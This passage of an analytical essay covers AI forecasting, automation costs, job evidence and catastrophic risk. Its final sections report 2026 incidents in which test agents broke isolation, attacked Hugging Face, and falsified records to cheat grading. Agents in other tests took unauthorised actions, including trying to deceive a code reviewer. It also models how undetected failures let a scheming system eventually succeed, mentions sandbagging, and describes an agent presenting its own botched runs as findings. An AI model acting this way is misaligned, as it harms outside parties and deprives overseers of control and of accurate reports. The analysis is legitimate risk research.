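| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

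The forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, too low for OSWorld and Cybench, and almost exact for the other two tests. Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Following the trend in test scores therefore seems to work fairly well over a year, but it neither requires nor supports a belief that AI will soon do everything.

The revenue figure is more surprising. Even people who expected rapid change predicted only about half of it, although sceptics often argue that models improve at tests much faster than they become useful. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that forecasters would have predicted $19.2 billion if they had used the correct one and the fastest growth that many of them assumed, which is still far too low. The group overestimated public concern about technology. It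 expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Revenue shows that people find the systems worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much work people can leave to them. Naam is much less optimistic about that. He reads OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks as showing that the 80% time horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 92.5% over the same period. If Naam is right, a forecaster who relied on benchmarks alone would have expected much more progress in everyday research than OpenAI's staff got. However, his evidence comes from one company, and employees may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

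In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin calls the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. He discusses odd attempts to measure it, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

### What each method predicted

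People who forecast from failures have a poor record on individual tests. They underestimated how soon models would solve the grids and the games, and even the designers of the games misjudged which human advantage would last. They did better with broader claims. New easy failures kept appearing after models overcame the old ones, and the agents that Rabanser and colleagues studied became accurate much faster than they became reliable.

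People who forecast from successes correctly predicted that scores would keep rising and that rivals would soon match a leader's results. They made their worst errors when they used a demonstration to predict when software would replace people in dangerous or complicated work.

Chollet and colleagues suggest a rule that would have prevented many of these errors. They think current methods can reliably automate a task if the model's training covers enough knowledge of the field and something can check the results. Programming contests and grid puzzles meet both conditions. Judging philosophical arguments does not meet the second, and when a car drives itself, a failed attempt can kill someone before anything checks it.

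The rule doesn't predict when a company will train a model on a task. In April 2026, the best model in Stanford's comparison still misread about half of the clocks it was shown. Yet reading clocks seems ideal for training, because a simple program could draw millions of clock faces and label each with the correct time. Clocks may be harder for these models than they look, or perhaps no company has thought them worth the effort.

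## What this means for forecasts about jobs

Whether a task is worth automating depends on cost as well as ability. Few offices have an automatic checker like Lean, so somebody has to read the model's output, redo it when it is wrong, and deal with the mistakes that nobody noticed in time. Forecasting the effect on jobs therefore requires knowing how well systems do ordinary work on a typical attempt, and how much their errors cost. A system's best result and its silliest mistake are little evidence of either.

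### When AI is cheaper than a person

Suppose that a person charges h dollars for a task. An employer could instead pay a dollars for a model's attempt and c dollars for someone to check it, and give the task to the person after all if the attempt fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, this costs on average

a + c + (1 − p)h

which is less than h whenever

a + c < ph

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it, and a model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Having a person redo the failures adds an average of $20 per task. If checking the model's work costs $20, the average cost is 2 + 20 + 20 = $42. If checking costs $90, because the checker has to repeat most of the work, the average cost with the same model is 2 + 90 + 20 = $112, and the employer would do better without AI.

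A system with a high failure rate can still be useful. When checking costs $20, the model breaks even at a success rate of 22%, so an employer could save a little money with a system that fails three times out of four. When checking costs $90, the model has to succeed 92% of the time to break even. A cheaper model would hardly help, since even a free one would save only another $2.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, puts real figures into this formula. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the professional's work cost $361 on average, and checking a model's version cost $86.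 The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than the professional. A figure below 1 means that using the model raised the cost.

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Price of the model alone | One attempt, with checking and redoing | Repeated attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
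| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional, but the saving fell to about 15% once somebody had to check its work. GPT-4o was the cheapest model in the table and the only one that cost more than it saved. The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is too generous if a model fails the same tasks every time. Patwardhan and colleagues think the assumption is also too harsh, because people can improve their instructions after seeing what went wrong.

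In these figures, any work that the experts did not prefer also counts as worthless. When a second group of experts looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. An employer willing to accept such work would save more than the figures suggest.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that the checker catches every mistake. If a serious mistake gets through with probability u and does L dollars of damage, the average cost per task rises by u × L. In the example with cheap checking, AI saves $58 per task. If one task in 1,000 contains an unnoticed mistake that costs $100,000, the average cost per task with AI rises by $100, from $42 to $142, which more than cancels the saving. Few tests include enough tasks to reveal an error that rare.

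A rate of one in 1,000 is plausible. When GPT-5's work lost to a human's in GDPval, experts judged it catastrophic about 3% of the time, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is up to 2% of all its work, and a checker who caught 95% of these cases would miss about one task in 1,000. People make catastrophic mistakes too, so only the damage beyond theirs counts against AI. Patwardhan and colleagues left catastrophic mistakes by both AI and people out of their cost estimates.

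Such errors do reach customers. Fortune mentions two reports, both full of fabrications, that the consultancy Deloitte produced for governments in Australia and Canada in 2025. Deloitte's clients were paying for work they could rely on without redoing it, so a few invented sources could cost the firm more than it saved by drafting the reports faster.

Tasks that look equally suitable for AI can carry very different risks. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations. The models scored each task from 0 to 5 on how much an expert could save with AI after checking its work, and on the added risk of harm. Tasks done by health data specialists and document management specialists had similar scores for savings (3.71 and 3.74) but very different scores for risk (3.58 and 2.69). Only one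 of the 74 high-risk tasks, most of which were in cybersecurity, had a high score for savings.

These ratings are judgments generated by models, and human experts checked only some of them, so they do not measure how often AI causes harm. But Chawla and colleagues reasonably argue that although better models should make fewer mistakes of their own, people will still try to trick them, and a more capable system can do more damage when somebody succeeds.

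### Tests of whole pieces of work

Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model in the original GDPval results, produced work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of freelance work from the same month, gave a very different impression. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly collected by paying freelancers for samples of past work. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as no worse than the professional's.

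The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although experts had preferred its work to a professional's on 39% of GDPval's tasks. Much of the gap comes from the type of work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many freelance projects require an agent to design something and check whether it looks right. In one project, the agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted one lasting eight minutes.

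GDPval also gives the model all the context it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Prompting GPT-5 to look at its finished pages removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and experts preferred its work about five percentage points more often. Some of the sloppy mistakes in such tests therefore disappear when somebody asks the model to check for them.

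By July 2026 the best result on the freelance projects had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The new models also had a better set-up than earlier ones, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The rise therefore reflects both better models and more favourable conditions.

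By the cost rule, 15.8% is far from enough to replace freelancers in general. On an average project of $633, a client who couldn't tell which projects would succeed would save money only if the agent and the checking together cost less than about $100. Fable 5's spending limit was $150, though it did not reach that limit on most projects. A client who gave it only the kinds of work it does well could save much more. Using it this way is already practical for some audio editing, logos and interactive charts, which even the agents of 2025 sometimes did as well as professionals.

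Checking the work is also harder than it looks. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, because its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client could discover this only by opening the 3D file. To save money, the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which it had tuned to match human verdicts on older models' work. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help researchers follow progress, but an employer who relied on it would accept a lot of bad work.

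METR's time horizon is measured on software tasks, and may be a reasonable guide to job losses in some office work but a poor one in design or music. In GDPval, models succeeded less often as tasks got longer. On the freelance projects, however, they did not do worse when the work had taken a person longer. They could write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe a piece of music that a professional would finish quickly.

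### How good is good enough?

In April 2026 researchers at MIT published a study that tested 41 models on more than 11,000 text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's descriptions of jobs. According to Fortune, people with experience in each job scored the results from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use the work without edits. By late 2025 the models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, which meant "superior" work, never exceeded 50%.

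Both figures describe the same work, and which one matters depends on the job. A routine email only has to be good enough, but a client who pays a leading lawyer expects better. The models did better on the written tasks of construction and maintenance workers than on those of lawyers and IT staff, but paperwork is a small part of a builder's job, so models that do it well put few builders' jobs at risk.

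Epoch AI reached the figure of 65% in a different way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the requirements its employees have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece would have gone back for revision, whereas about two thirds of the work in the MIT study was ready to use.

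One of Astra's mistakes would have been easy to miss for a manager who read only its report. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two newest leading ones, and none met the standard for employees.

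Partial credit can make a system look much closer to replacing a worker than it is. On the 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the top system, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% when unfinished work earns some credit but completes only 45.9% of the tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI used the partial-credit score to claim a lead over Claude Fable 5.2 when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also said that Astra had gained 6.2 percentage points on a second, internal version of GDPval, but an employer cannot tell from a gain alone how much of the work is usable.

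OpenAI gave a more helpful figure at the same launch. The company says Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts, which is still too low for work that nobody checks.

### One weak task in a job

Even a perfect score on these tests would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well-defined and relatively self-contained. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* reports early 2026 results from APEX, a family of tests that removed some of this structure. The latest models completed 64% to 78% of tasks in law, medicine, consulting and finance when the steps were set out for them. When agents had to work out the steps themselves, using several programs and complicated files, the best succeeded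 about 25% of the time, and 40% after several tries. The agents' most common failure was losing track of their goal.

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why one weakness can matter so much. He named his theory after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although the rest of the shuttle had cost billions and worked. In a simple version, a product that would be worth V if every task went perfectly is actually worth

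V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. This is the multiplication that makes long chains of steps unreliable, applied to value. With ten tasks at 0.99, the product keeps 90% of its value. If one of them drops to 0.5, it keeps only 46%, however good the other nine are.

An AI that does nine tenths of a job very well may therefore be unable to replace the person who does it, and can make that person more valuable. In a job with ten tasks, if nine have a quality of 0.8, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 7% of V. If AI brings those nine up to 0.99, the same improvement in the tenth adds 45% of V. The worker who can do the last task well is then worth more than six times as much to the firm as before.

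The theory fits some jobs, such as programming, much better than others, such as translation. An otherwise excellent program that leaks customers' passwords may be worth less than nothing, while a translator who gets one of ten separate documents wrong can still sell the other nine. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan's keynote at a machine-learning conference, divides a programmer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. Narayanan thinks AI speeds up only the building, which was perhaps a third of the work. Even if building took no time, a team could finish at most 1.5 times as much.

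### Changing the job to suit the machine

Firms can rearrange a job so that the AI is mostly given tasks it can do. A factory whose AI cannot read dials can install digital sensors instead of waiting for a better model. A company whose agent mishandles rambling emails can make its customers fill in a form. These changes are elicitation on the scale of a business. People who judge AI by its performance under favourable conditions can fairly reply to the O-ring argument that employers have a strong incentive to create those conditions.

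Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in its office as a small business. The Argument recounts that employees talked Claude into stocking tungsten cubes and honouring discounts they had only claimed to have. The shop lost money for months. Anthropic then added a second AI as chief executive to oversee the goals while the first did the tasks. The shop eventually made a profit, although the chief executive still allowed too many refunds.

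A firm can also automate a single task within a job. Epoch removed basic charts from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate making them. Nobody lost a job over this, but each task automated leaves employees with less to do, and a firm may eventually need fewer of them.

Narayanan agrees that powerful technologies bring their benefits through reorganisation, and he bases his main argument for slow change on this. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power but kept the belts and gears that carried power through the building, and they gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years and required new ways to train and hire workers. He expects AI to need a similar reorganisation, also over decades, and says it has barely begun,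 even in software.

The comparison may overstate the delay. A firm can reorganise its software team without rebuilding a factory, and a new company can design its work around AI from the start. But hospitals, courts and banks have rules about who may do what, and a better model does not change those rules.

### What has happened to output and employment

Programmers adopted AI early, so its effects should appear first in their work. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a program) rose to 2.09 times the baseline. But pull requests are a poor measure of how much useful software gets finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

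The gap between 180% and 30% is about what we would expect from Narayanan's division of the job, which limits the second figure to 50%. However, his one third is only a rough estimate, and releases are an imperfect measure because a team might put more into each one. Both studies show people producing more with AI, but neither shows how many programmers a firm will want.

That depends on demand as well as productivity:

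jobs = total output ÷ output per worker

If every worker produces twice as much, employment halves unless customers want more, which they often do. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more of them and for years employed more tellers, who spent less of their time counting money. The number of tellers eventually fell, once customers could bank by phone. Narayanan adds that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and that hospitals employ more radiologists than when Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. These examples refute the idea that automating a task always destroys the job, but they don't show how much more software or legal advice people will want.

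Evidence from the freelance market is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies profit if people believe that AI creates work. Freelancers who do other work could also be worse off even as AI projects grow.

The most disputed evidence concerns young workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University asked whether these workers were "canaries in the coal mine". The economists found that, among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. The Argument also cites this figure. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put the gap at 19%.

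Critics point out that interest rates rose and technology companies ended a long hiring boom at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Both changes would hurt young programmers in particular, even without AI. The Argument also mentions research in which the rate of job growth across all ages rose by one percentage point in industries highly exposed to AI, relative to other industries. The two results are compatible, since an industry can grow while it hires fewer beginners. The 16% is also a relative figure, so it does not mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs.

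Narayanan and his colleagues looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs and found that every one was under financial pressure, which suggests that AI was a convenient excuse. But a company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and that loss of jobs would appear only in figures like those from Stanford.

There is a good economic reason to expect beginners to feel the effects first. A senior colleague usually checks their work anyway, so checking is not an extra cost of using AI. In the $100 example, if a beginner's work also needs $20 of checking, the total is $120. With AI, the average is 2 + 20 + 0.2 × 120 = $46, so the saving grows from $58 to $74. Beginners' tasks also tend to come with clear instructions, and models do best on such tasks. This doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, but it makes that explanation more plausible for beginners than for senior staff.

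### The forecasts and the measures behind them

In the best-known prediction of rapid job losses, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He relies mainly on what the strongest models can do and how fast they are improving. The rise in AI's success rate on freelance projects from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year supports his view of the speed, and the effort of checking AI's work is a reason to single out entry-level jobs.

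But his forecast depends on several things that no capability score measures. Typical attempts have to become good enough, firms have to reorganise around them, and demand must not grow enough to offset the labour saved. For unemployment to reach 10%, people who lose these jobs, or are never hired for them, must also fail to find other work. Each of these could happen within five years, but a forecaster who considers only the best models has little evidence about the first and none about the rest.

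The MIT researchers based their forecast on typical work, held to the fixed standard of what a manager would accept without edits. They estimate that by 2029 most models will meet that standard on 80% to 95% of text-based tasks, but that widespread automation may still be some way off where people tolerate few errors. At those rates, a firm that can check the work cheaply would save a lot of money on most of it, while one that can't would have between one task in 20 and one in five go wrong without knowing which.

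Narayanan and Kapoor predict a transformation as large as the industrial revolution, but over decades. They base this on the history of earlier technologies and on a study Kapoor helped to lead, in which reliability rose far less than accuracy. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. He expects people to become something like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. But a crane replaced many people pulling ropes, so the comparison doesn't settle how many operators a firm will need.

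Their historical argument, like the example of self-driving cars, is weaker for work that a firm can check cheaply and reorganise quickly. Narayanan himself allows for another exception, saying that the framework holds unless something like self-improving AI makes the future unlike the past. He doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work, because a better model would not speed up clinical trials or changes inside organisations.

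Amodei's five years end in May 2030. If unemployment has not risen much by then and firms are hiring graduates as before, his forecast will have failed. That outcome would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view but would not confirm it, since they describe a process that takes decades. A large fall in office employment at firms whose output kept growing would be evidence against them, especially if the fall spread from programmers to accountants and lawyers.

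## What this means for the risk of global catastrophe

An attacker may need an AI system to succeed only once, so a system can be useful to an attacker even if it fails too often for an employer, who has to deal with every mistake.

AI could contribute to a global catastrophe in at least three ways. In misuse, people deliberately use a system to do harm. In an accident, a system makes a mistake that causes unintended harm. In loss of control, as defined by a United Nations scientific panel, humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the panel's first report.

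### Why a failed test proves little about misuse

Attackers choose the task and the model, set the system up as well as they can, and often get to try again, so the risk depends on the best the system can do in their hands. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can put a lower bound on this but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that much, but one that fails may only need a better harness or some further training to succeed.

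Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. Other testers then built a better harness, and the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone relying on the first test would have judged the model nearly harmless in this respect.

Repeated attempts make it even harder to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Suppose an attacker will make 100 independent attempts, and a tester wants to show that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%. To establish this at the 95% confidence level, the tester would have to run about 5,800 attempts and see them all fail. That is 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make.

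This calculation assumes that the tester and the attacker use the same set-up, but the attacker may have a better one. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers must be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Testers have some advantages, since a company can give them a version of the model without safety training or train it further on the dangerous task. They lose most of these advantages if the company publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. A hostile government may also have more money and expertise than any testing organisation.

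Taken literally, the argument would prevent us from ever calling a model too weak, even one that can barely write a sentence. A more practical standard compares the testers' effort with the attacker's. If skilled testers with more access and a larger budget than the likely attacker come nowhere near succeeding, the attacker will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse, but doubt current tests are thorough enough.

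Some published results are not meant to show a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Its figures are useful for tracking the trend, which in February 2026 was a doubling every 4.7 months, but they should not reassure anyone about what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

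A system might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which would make its failures even weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

### What the companies have promised

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. It describes what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, such as protecting the model's parameters better, adding safeguards against misuse or pausing development.

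These promises depend on elicitation. If a company tests its model badly, it may wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold and not apply the promised safeguards. The first frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to allow for this with a safety margin, in which the companies would watch for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, giving them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows how large the gap between the weaker and the dangerous abilities is. A better harness could bring out both at once, as the jump from 5% to 71% suggests.

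In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. On loss of control, they mostly describe research the company hopes to do. They often say that the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which leaves the decision for later. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

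The grades measure only what companies have written down, and a company may test its models carefully without having promised to. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a framework alone is poor evidence that a company tried hard to find dangerous abilities. When a company says that its model is too weak to help an attacker, outsiders need to know who tested the model, with what tools and budget, and how close it came to being able to help.

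### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI has tried to give models a realistic chance to show what they can do. It built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, that an intruder can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

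AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. This improvement could be luck, because with only ten attempts each, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second. Better evidence of progress is that the newer version finished a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

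Judging AI by its failures can understate the risk from attackers, who can try repeatedly. The first version failed seven times out of ten, a record a company would not want in an employee, but an attacker who makes five independent attempts at a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of getting in at least once. The models were also still improving when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised their scores.

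In other ways the simulation made the task too easy. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, poorly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models against a defended network without supporting software, known as a harness, to measure what each model could do alone. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end, but that the resulting ranking no longer held once the models had a cheap harness. Attackers can use a harness, so a model's rank without one is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

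### Novices in a biology laboratory

Breaking into computers suits AI unusually well, because a model can do all the work itself and immediately check whether it has succeeded. Making a biological weapon would require a person to do skilled work by hand, so the question there is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the system than without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. About half the participants could only use the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,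 with the companies' safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), even though the models outperformed experts on written biology tests. Participants with AI lost some confidence in it during the trial, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical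 significance. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give ordinary novices a very large benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. A more skilled user might have got better help. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and the right materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

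*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, which suggests that the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only reason the help was so limited. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

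Forecasts of how much better models will help novices depend on why the novices failed. Better models could help them a lot if the text was wrong, but will help only a little if nobody can learn laboratory work from text. Accurate advice doesn't guarantee successful laboratory work, and only another trial with newer models would show how much difference it makes.

Both best and typical performance therefore matter for misuse. Results like AISI's are relevant to small, skilled groups, which may be able to recreate the best set-up. To forecast how many unskilled people could become dangerous, we need to know what they typically achieve, and the trial measures that more directly than any benchmark.

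### Would a blundering system be caught?

Sceptics have a good argument against fears of losing control of AI. A system that advises people to walk to the car wash when they want to wash their car seems unlikely to carry out a secret plan over several months. Sooner or later it would make a silly mistake, and people would notice and shut it down.

The argument works if people notice the mistakes. Suppose that each attempt to do something forbidden succeeds with probability p. When an attempt fails, people notice with probability d and stop the system for good. If they don't notice, it tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

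p / (p + (1 − p)d)

because each attempt ends in success with probability p and in detection with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise the situation is the same as before. The table shows the results for several values.

| Chance of success per attempt | People notice 5% of failures | People notice 50% of failures | People notice 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% | 10% |
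| 50% | 95% | 67% | 51% |

Frequent failures are reassuring only if people are watching closely enough to notice them. A system that fails nine times out of ten, but can keep trying until someone notices a failure, has a 69% chance of eventually succeeding if people notice only one failure in 20. If they notice half, the chance falls to 18%.

The same calculation applies to human attackers. AISI's simulated network had no penalty for setting off alarms, so d was effectively zero and an intruder could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, and defenders noticed half of the failures and locked the intruder out, the chance of eventual success would be 46%.

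Companies can run many copies of a model at once. If people stop every copy after catching one, extra copies bring the outcome sooner but don't make success more likely. If the other copies keep running, ten independent copies that each have an 18% chance of success have about an 86% chance of at least one success.

The formula leaves out several things that could help the defenders. A system that cannot do a task at all gains nothing from trying again, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. People may also discover a successful attempt and undo its effects. But the formula also assumes that the system learns nothing from its failures, which may be too optimistic for a model that can read a record of its earlier attempts.

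### Agents that reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about how well people notice. The most serious was in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of the outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She explains in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that most of the attackers were looking for information about the test's automatic marking so that they could cheat.

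The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Hindustan Times reports that they compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. According to Cotra, the agents were not trying hard to hide from people, although some falsified parts of their records to fool the marking software. Seven months earlier, someone might have assumed that an operation involving hundreds of agents would be too clumsy to go unnoticed for a week.

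AISI had its own incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report*. In ten of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

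AISI's security staff noticed the activity three days after it began, then stopped all the tests within about an hour. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident supports both sides of the argument, because the agent was caught, as the sceptics would predict, but not immediately, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it was running.

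Critics of the more alarming interpretations point to human error. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, an Israeli company that oversaw tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google hacked real systems. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says that his company set up the barriers incorrectly, that the models did not defeat them, and that the problem was easy to fix. He puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade at "very close to zero".

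If he is right, the incidents in his company's tests show less about the models' ability to escape, but they still show what the models did once a barrier was missing. AISI's case doesn't depend on a faulty barrier, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. However, it had never told them to leave real people alone, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that they could complete the task only by going outside the rules. AISI does not know to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary use, but much better evidence that they can do them.

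### From an incident to a catastrophe

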